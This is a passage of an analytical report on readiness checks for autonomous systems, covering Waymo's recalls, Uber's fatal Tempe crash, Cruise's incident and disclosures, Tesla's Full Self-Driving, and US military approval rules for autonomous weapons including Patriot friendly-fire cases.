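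### One release, from rollout to recall

Waymo's software release of August 20, 2025, which the company describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), shows what the process can miss. Waymo's procedure is to put such a release through the review and then send it to the fleet gradually. Most cars had this one by mid-September.

The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Combined with the new predictions, this feature sometimes caused the software to classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. The feature had not caused this behavior before, and the new predictions presumably looked like an improvement.

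Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, after the gradual rollout had ended. Engineers found the cause in October. On October 30, the Field Safety Committee, which deals with problems in service, ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule. Every affected car had it by November 17, eight weeks after the first known case. Police issued 12 citations in that time, and no car hit anyone. The Safety Board decided on a formal recall on December 2, after considering, among other things, how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

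The fix may not have been enough. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began examining the fix on November 6, 2026, and that most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after the repair. The rate may still have fallen, because the count covers nearly a year of driving after the fix and only about two months before it. Even so, the cars kept passing school buses after Waymo had judged the repaired software ready.

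### Hazards without a malfunction

Those cars made bad decisions even though nothing in them was broken. Older safety standards for cars, above all ISO 26262, deal mainly with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a crashed computer. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as built but the design cannot cope with the situation, or when people misuse the system in a foreseeable way.

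Under the standard, engineers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone has identified them. They reduce the known hazards by changing the design or restricting its use. They then search for unknown hazards until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo's ninth criterion follows the same logic. If testers keep finding new ways for a car to cause serious injury, many more probably remain.

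UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists the subjects that a developer's safety case must address, including maintenance, the behavior of people around the car and the limits of machine learning. It also requires an independent assessment of the safety case, and calls for measurements that would reveal false claims in it once the cars are in service. If a safety case claims that cars stay out of closed lanes, each entry into a closed lane is evidence against that claim, and engineers should revisit the safety case.

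The safety standard UL 4600 does not specify how safe a car must be, and ISO 21448 leaves developers to justify their own acceptance criteria. American law does not require companies to follow either standard. Following them makes it harder to overlook a hazard, but a developer could set low safety targets, document them thoroughly and still conform.

### The company judges its own evidence

Waymo writes the criteria, sets the targets, produces most of the evidence and decides whether that evidence is good enough. Its *Safe to Deploy* explains that the industry has no consensus on how to show readiness, and that Waymo hopes to guide other developers and regulators by publishing its approach. Somebody had to write the first version, and nobody outside the company had comparable experience running a large driverless service. Publishing the criteria at least lets outsiders point out what is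 missing.

Phil Koopman, the safety engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, has argued for years that developers need independent checks on their safety claims. His objection that a good average does not excuse negligent driving also applies to the school buses. Passing a stopped school bus is illegal no matter how many other drivers do it, so if the Safety Board counted the human rate in the car's favor, it used a benchmark that the law does not recognize. The filing shows only that the board looked at the human rate, and the board did order a recall.

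One remedy is outside testing. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a third-party driving test on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. The software showed 6 of the 14 skills tested. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate, and the test revealed dangerous situations the researchers had not known about. An examiner could clearly keep a system like that off the road, but would find it much harder to tell a very good commercial system from an excellent one. A company that knew the test could also tune its software to pass.

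Regulators could also require developers to publish their targets. Outsiders could then see, without access to the software, whether Waymo had promised, for example, one incursion into roadworks per million freeway miles or one per ten million, and compare that with the actual rate.

### The crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were involved in about 180 crashes with an injury, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 1,020 that average drivers would have had over the same distance. They were involved in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 for average drivers.

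Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The crash rates for human drivers come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. Waymo adjusts these rates to reflect where in each city its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others. It also assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human rate to account for them.

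These adjustments could favor Waymo, but they are too small to explain the gap between Waymo and human drivers. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. The human benchmark varies from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, which makes the size of the reduction in any one city less certain. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 is still about two thirds lower than the Phoenix benchmark.

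An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. It had 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where there was little data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types instead of their frequency, is also broadly consistent with Waymo's figures.

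Robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people are on board to be hurt, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That may explain some of their advantage, regardless of how well they drive. But Waymo's data also showed 82 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag, a measure that depends less on the number of passengers. The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

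Waymo's crash record is good evidence that its process has, on the whole, approved software that crashes less than human drivers do. It is weaker evidence about the next release, because it combines miles driven by many versions. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the comparison cannot show whether Waymo was right to start offering rides on them.

### The return to the freeway

Waymo restricted its public freeway rides twice in the spring of 2026 and stopped them that November, a year after they began. The account below follows NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) for the spring incidents and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) for the autumn.

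| 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix six times | The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how cars responded to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | The committee restricted freeway driving the next day, the Safety Board ordered a recall on June 8, and cars began returning to freeways on June 25 with new software |
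| October 1 to November 9 | Waymo recorded eleven more closed-lane incidents | The DMV barred Waymo from California freeways on November 11, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide |

The June software was supposed to recognize construction zones better, slow down near them and give them priority over other hazards. Waymo judged it ready, and within about three months its cars were entering closed lanes again. The company reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents. A measure based on crashes would therefore have missed the problem. This supports Waymo's decision to use other criteria as well, although it still approved the software under those criteria.

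Waymo keeps its targets secret, so outsiders cannot tell what went wrong. The Safety Board may have accepted a rate of incursions that was too high for the DMV, in which case Waymo would need to raise its standards. Or the board may have expected almost no incursions because the tests made the repair look more effective than it was, in which case Waymo would need to improve its simulations and road tests. Without a count of how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly, outsiders also cannot tell from the eleven incidents whether the repair helped.

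The filings suggest a weakness in how the software ranks competing aims. In May, some cars entered roadworks because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. At the school buses, it gave too much weight to keeping out of the way. Each aim was sensible, but engineers could test each one separately without discovering when the software would wrongly put it first.

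Waymo narrowed the operating domain before it had finished repairing the software. On April 20, an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The company restricted driving where such floods were likely the same day, and its Safety Board ordered a recall four days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still working on a permanent fix.

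In May, Waymo's own committee imposed restrictions within a day. In the autumn, Waymo had counted eight closed-lane incidents by November 6 and three more on November 9, but it did not call a general halt until after the DMV's order. The filings show why it matters that somebody outside the company can refuse to let the cars operate. They contain no mention of a rival or a deadline, so they give no evidence that competition kept the cars on the freeway.

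Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported two further recalls on November 23. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had fixed before it filed the recall. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways.

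The DMV's order also covers Waymo's driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore cannot test driverless cars on the state's freeways to show that its corrections work, and will have to rely on simulation, test tracks, cars with a safety driver or driving in other states. Waymo also relied on evidence gathered before launch when it returned to the freeways in June, but this time the DMV will decide whether such evidence is enough.

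## Did competition weaken readiness checks at Uber, Cruise and Tesla?

Uber, Cruise and Tesla all set out to build driverless taxis in competition with Waymo, and federal agencies have investigated all three. Uber decided in 2017 that one employee was enough to supervise an unfinished system on public roads. Cruise decided that its cars could carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Tesla decided first that its customers could supervise its driving software, and later that some of its taxis needed no supervision. As with Boeing, blaming competition requires an existing check, a change that weakened it, and records that link the change to a rival or a deadline.

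### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental software, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The timeline below follows the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

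| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either standing still or moving along the next lane | Continued |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first standing still, then moving along the next lane | Continued |
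| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned a path around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Began a one-second delay before any emergency action |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and started to slow gently |
| 0.02 | No change | The operator took the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it erased the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily toward the car's lane. Uber knew that people jaywalk. It trained its operators with motorized dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

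Once the software recognized the emergency, the built-in delay used up most of the remaining time. If avoiding a collision required hard braking (more than about three quarters of what the SUV could manage on that road), the software waited one second before braking hard. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason, which is also dangerous. The operator was supposed to react during that second, but no alarm sounded when it began. Afterward, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it could only reduce the speed of impact.

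The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber turned this off whenever its own software was driving, because the two radar systems used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Uber and Volvo resolved the technical conflict between their systems within nine months of the crash.

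With both kinds of braking restricted, safety depended on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee had sat beside the operator to log events. Uber dropped that position after it installed a tablet that made logging easier, and told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. The Board accepted that the tablet simplified the work, but found that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. Uber also had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom checked the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rules on phones.

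The Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors, and traced these to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Arizona required no application for tests with a person in the car, so no outside authority had reviewed the program for approval.

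That finding does not show that competition caused the crash. A company may neglect safety because it is racing a rival, because its managers lack experience or because nobody requires it to do better. The Board did not choose among these explanations.

### Demonstrations, deadlines and Waymo

The evidence of pressure comes mostly from journalists who obtained internal documents. *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that Uber was having trouble reaching a target of 13 miles between interventions by the human driver. Waymo reported nearly 5,600 miles between interventions in California. The two companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 400 times.

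Uber nevertheless planned to open a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018). Autofile describes growing pressure to meet that goal and to give the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a glitch-free ride when he visited in April.

Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees in 2018 and saw internal emails. The employees said that leaders of Uber's self-driving unit feared the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the program and wanted to impress him. In November 2017, a product manager circulated a requirement that the car give no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were switching off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply in an emergency.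 A few weeks later, they restored some of its ability to swerve but not to brake hard.

The email gave safety as the reason, although the sequence of events looks damning. A sudden maneuver could cause a crash if neither the operator nor nearby drivers reacted in time. The passage Business Insider quotes does not mention the demonstration. The Board also found that Uber had not completely disabled hard braking by the time of the crash, because the car could still brake hard after the one-second delay if that would prevent a collision. Fewer false alarms make a ride both safer and smoother, so the engineers may have meant what they wrote and also helped the demonstration.

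Uber's decision to remove the second operator is easier to connect with speed. The company had required two people in each car, and it dropped that rule despite some employees' safety concerns, according to Morris. The change let Uber log more miles without hiring twice as many drivers, and miles were one of its main measures of progress. Uber later conceded that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives". Employees told Business Insider that bonuses for reaching milestones made these incentives worse. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had ended them.

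Days before the fatal crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager at Uber, emailed executives complaining of poorly trained drivers and accidents "nearly every other day", and proposed putting a co-driver back in each vehicle (Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018)). Uber had no independent assessor who could have acted on the warning.

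The best-known evidence of a race is a text from February 2016, in which the engineer Anthony Levandowski told Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, that self-driving was a race they had to win and that "second place is first looser". Kalanick agreed, according to CBS News' *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle*, which covered his testimony in a lawsuit brought by Waymo. Levine and Somerville reported from the same trial that he considered self-driving cars a matter of survival for Uber and resented trailing Waymo. But both men had lost their jobs before Uber removed the second operator, so their messages explain why Uber entered the race and are weak evidence of what their successors were thinking.

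After the crash, Khosrowshahi told employees "we have screwed up" (Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*). The pressure for a public success continued, and at a meeting that September, the unit's senior leaders heard that they needed to demonstrate something "very publicly by 2019". Uber returned to public roads on December 20, 2018, with two people in each car, Volvo's emergency braking switched on and no delay before Uber's own system braked. It also limited its cars to 25 mph and later confined them to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Uber tightened its safeguards despite the deadline, though by then regulators and investigators were watching.

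### Cruise: what the car did and what the company told regulators

Cruise, about 80 percent owned by General Motors (GM), expanded quickly. It began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. By then it was considering expanding to Phoenix, Austin, Nashville, Japan and Dubai. In its 2022 annual report, GM said Cruise aimed to offer its services "as soon as possible", with safety as the "gating metric" for expansion. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise sell rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet.

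On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who had crossed against the signal and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which ran over her. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that an ordinary human driver would probably have hit her too. After the collision, the car's automated system stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

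Exponent's analysis, which Cruise (2024) filed with the commission, shows how several small errors combined. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software located her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car therefore tried to pull over into the outermost lane, as it was programmed to do after a side collision, instead of staying where it was, as it would have after a frontal one. It was already in the outermost lane, but the software didn't detect this because its map mislabeled the edge of the road. The car could have traveled up to 100 feet, but it stopped at 20 because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

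This was a failure of readiness, because Cruise had approved a design that depended on locating the impact correctly. Moving out of the road after a minor bump is sensible, but it is dangerous if somebody is under the car. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would have checked before driving on. Cruise's safety record could not have exposed the fault, because its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, and so the record contained no example of what they would do after hitting one.

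By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, but the company did not clearly disclose this to officials. When Cruise briefed NHTSA, the DMV and the mayor's office that day, its staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. Poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud in those meetings, and the company's first two written reports to NHTSA left it out. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month.

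Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. It did not interview the regulators, and it could not determine conclusively which video the DMV had seen. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024), law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that the firm's clients included both companies and that its report left out GM's internal discussions. Readers therefore cannot tell from the report whether GM was pushing Cruise to move faster.

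In November 2024, Cruise went beyond its lawyers' findings and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, having already agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA and $112,500 to settle with the California commission. All three penalties were for what Cruise told the authorities, not for its decision to put the software on the road. Together they came to about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on the company.

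In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. Competition helped end the program, but this does not show that competition had lowered the program's standards.

The records suggest a commercial motive for Cruise's silence. Early news reports blamed its car for the whole accident when the company wanted to expand in the city, and one executive described the company as "under siege". Senior managers concentrated on proving that the other driver was at fault. On the afternoon after the crash, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it. Cruise kept its cars running that day with a known fault whose cause it had only begun to investigate.

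An employee told Quinn Emanuel's lawyers that Cruise staff had abandoned the company's playbook for serious incidents because it was "too manually intensive", a reason unrelated to competition. Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both treated Cruise's wider safety processes as outside their task, so their work cannot show whether Cruise had relaxed any test before deploying the cars.

### Tesla's customers as supervisors

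Tesla took a different approach to driverless service. In October 2020, it began sending software called Full Self-Driving to a small group of customers. The software steers, brakes and follows a route through city streets, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla later added "Supervised" to the name.

From the autumn of 2021, Tesla chose additional users by a safety score based on their driving. It lowered the required score in steps, then dropped the requirement in November 2022 and opened the software to everyone in North America who had bought it. No federal agency had to approve the release. About three months later, Tesla recalled nearly 363,000 cars because the software could break traffic laws, for example by rolling through stop signs.

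Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued for wide release in a 2016 company plan. He expected regulators around the world to want evidence from about six billion miles of driving, which only customers could supply. He also argued that assisted driving, used correctly, was already safer than a person driving alone, so it would be "morally reprehensible" to delay its release for fear of bad press.

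The arithmetic supports him. If 500,000 customers each drove 20 miles a day with the software on, they would cover the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation within four weeks. They would also run into rare situations that a small test fleet might never encounter, and Tesla could use the recordings to improve the software.

Critics answer that those miles measure the driver and the software together, while a driverless taxi has only the software. When a driver takes over in time, the crash that the software was about to cause never enters the statistics. To measure the software alone, Tesla would have to simulate what would have happened after each takeover, much as Waymo used simulation to predict its collision rate. Comparisons with the average American car also favor Tesla, because its cars are newer and have better safety equipment.

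The other objection is that people supervise badly. Uber's operator in Tempe had three weeks of training and a camera pointed at her, and she still watched her phone. The NTSB called this a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Tesla's customers get no such training, and they have less reason to watch the software as it improves. In 2021, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy urged Tesla to deal with basic safety problems before it offered the software more widely.

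Supervised driving is a good way to expose faults, and Tesla is right that scale helps. But supervised driving alone cannot show how often the software would fail without a driver to correct it.

### Driverless taxis in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with an employee in the front seat. NHTSA soon began looking into apparent traffic violations by the cars (Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025)). In January 2026, Tesla began giving some rides without the employee. Starting with a few cars and later removing the employee from some rides at least resembles staged deployment.

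On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a few of its purpose-built Cybercabs into commercial service in the city. They have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a passenger could not take over. Tesla certified that they comply with every applicable federal standard. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026) to examine the data behind that claim and how far the certification relied on Tesla's own judgment that certain standards do not apply to a car without these controls. The audit mainly concerns equipment, so Tesla could pass it without showing that the software drives well.

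In October, NHTSA began a second inquiry, evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition, so this remains an allegation. If the robotaxis do speed in these zones, a supervising driver could correct the fault without anyone noticing a safety problem.

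Crash data cannot establish how safe the taxis are, because companies do not have to report their mileage. The fleet is also small. NHTSA estimates that its inquiry into speeding covers 1,000 vehicles. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would need seven and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Tesla's customers can cover that distance in weeks, but their miles are not interchangeable with the taxis' miles.

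Musk has often announced deadlines for self-driving, and in 2022 he promised a wide release by the end of the year. Tesla dropped the safety score about five weeks before that deadline. It may have done so to meet the deadline, but it could also have concluded from a year of results that the score was no longer necessary. Outsiders would need to know what Tesla required before it took the employee out of its taxis to judge whether it had relaxed anything there.

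### Which cases meet all three conditions?

None of these cases shows that competition weakened a readiness check. Uber's removal of the second operator comes closest, because Uber had a rule requiring one, dropped it, and explained that this let it run more cars. No record shows that Uber wanted more cars in order to launch by December or catch Waymo, but that is still the most likely explanation, given how far behind it was and how little time it had left. For the braking change, a document about a demonstration and an email giving a different reason are dated two days apart.

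Tesla meets the first two conditions with its safety score, but only the timing supports the third. The evidence does not establish even the first condition for Cruise's decision to deploy, although commercial motives probably influenced what the company told regulators afterward.

These results offer little reassurance. Boeing worked under detailed rules, so investigators could compare what it did with what the rules required. Uber had no safety plan to weaken, and Arizona had not asked for one. A company that writes down few acceptance criteria leaves little evidence that it relaxed them, even if competition is the reason it wrote down so few.

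## How do armed forces approve autonomous weapons, and has the push for speed weakened testing?

The US armed forces have had a written rule on autonomous weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense last revised in January 2023, sets out who must approve such a weapon, what they must check first and which weapons can skip the review. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the department (now also called the Department of War) to update the directive within 90 days. A year earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut about two thirds of the civilian posts in the office that oversees weapons tests.

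### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and rank possible targets and guide the missile.

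An operator may select a group of targets, but it must be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks. A weapon instructed to attack any tank of a certain model is choosing its own targets, so it counts as autonomous.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, although news reports often suggest it does. The policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each shot. A US government paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the setting. A commander may exercise the required judgment by deciding where and when to launch.

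A weapon's class also depends on how the military intends to use it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons could run fully autonomously but are in service as semi-autonomous ones only because of policy. Commanders need approval to switch such a weapon to autonomous use, but that restriction is easier to change than the weapon's design.

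Software that only recommends targets may fall outside the directive, which applies only to weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would close a gap, because an officer who approves each of a machine's recommendations in a few seconds may add little judgment.

### Who approves an autonomous weapon

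Every weapon goes through the Pentagon's ordinary procurement process. The directive adds a senior review for autonomous weapons, unless the answer to one of these questions is yes:

- Will the military use the weapon only in a semi-autonomous way, or does an earlier senior approval already cover it?
- Does it defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, with an operator supervising and only materiel (equipment, not people) as its targets?
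- Does it defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again with an operator supervising and only materiel as its targets?
- Does it use only non-lethal force against materiel, without physical impact or explosion?

If every answer is no, the weapon needs approval twice, and any of the three officials involved can refuse it each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
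| Who must approve | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow for it |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | The safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
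| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The early review is valuable because refusing a finished weapon means writing off years of spending. Boeing's engineers and Waymo's Safety Board faced their hardest questions when the product was nearly ready and the schedule was tightest. However, the three approvers are not fully independent, because they all work for the department that wants the weapon, and the under secretary for acquisition is responsible for delivering weapons on time.

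The directive requires that a weapon "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" without preventing the weapon from doing its job. The drafters added that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive itself sets no numerical threshold. Three officials decide what is acceptable for each weapon, whereas in civil aviation a failure's severity class determines how often it may happen.

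The written testing requirements are demanding. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries" and finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator. Testers must also look for unanticipated behavior. An enemy will study a weapon and try to deceive it, which other road users rarely do to a driverless car, so last year's test results may be of little use in predicting how the weapon will perform in battle this year.

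Changes to a weapon need further testing to confirm that its critical safety features still work. They need a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The directive does not define "substantially", so engineers who retrain a target-recognition model every month would have to decide each time whether the old approval still covers it, and it would be easiest to decide that it does.

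### The waiver, and how often the Pentagon uses the review

In cases of "urgent military need", any official who takes part in the senior review may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it. The waiver does not cover the testing requirements, which are in a separate section. A service that obtained a waiver would still have to test the weapon, but no senior official would have to judge whether the results were good enough.

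Congress has tried to make the process more visible. By law, the Pentagon must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The defense act for 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers and to cover legal reviews in its yearly reports, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

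There is still no public count of weapons that have gone through the senior review, failed it or received waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department was still largely silent on the subject nearly three years later. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of approved weapons would help an enemy. Yearly totals of approvals and refusals would reveal much less, and without them outsiders cannot judge whether the review is strict.

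### What the lawyers check

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it, including Britain, to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own rules require a similar review, and the directive applies them to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

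Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask, among other things, whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. They can answer the first question for a rifle from its design, but for an autonomous weapon they need to know how often its software misclassifies an ambulance as an army truck in the terrain and weather where the military will use it. Only testers can measure that error rate. The legal review therefore gives another group the power to object, but it relies on evidence from the tests.

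### Testers who do not answer to the program

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes three kinds of test. In developmental testing, contractors and the government look for flaws in the design. In operational testing, which happens before full production or deployment, the government alone checks whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing measures how well a weapon destroys its targets and survives attack.

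The Army, Navy and Air Force run these tests themselves. To check their work, Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. Congress acted after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed in tests, according to an August letter from members of the armed services committees (U.S. Senate, 2026). The director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress, approves the operational test plans of every major program, and publishes findings each year.

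This office is the military's closest equivalent to an independent assessor, because its staff do not answer to the service that wants the weapon. Under Directive 3000.09, it evaluates whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met their testing standards. Its director does not sign the approval, but the office has a representative on the working group that advises the three officials who do. Those officials can approve a weapon despite the office's objections.

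### How the Patriot failed in combat

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot is an air-defense missile system whose software classifies whatever its radar detects. It can launch automatically unless the crew intervenes. By 2003, it had been in service for almost two decades.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on March 23. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the criteria for identifying these missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of just those that Iraq might use. The crew had followed the rules of engagement, but the battery was working without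 its full communications equipment and had not loaded the codes for one of two identification signals. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed.

A day or two later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar. On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile.

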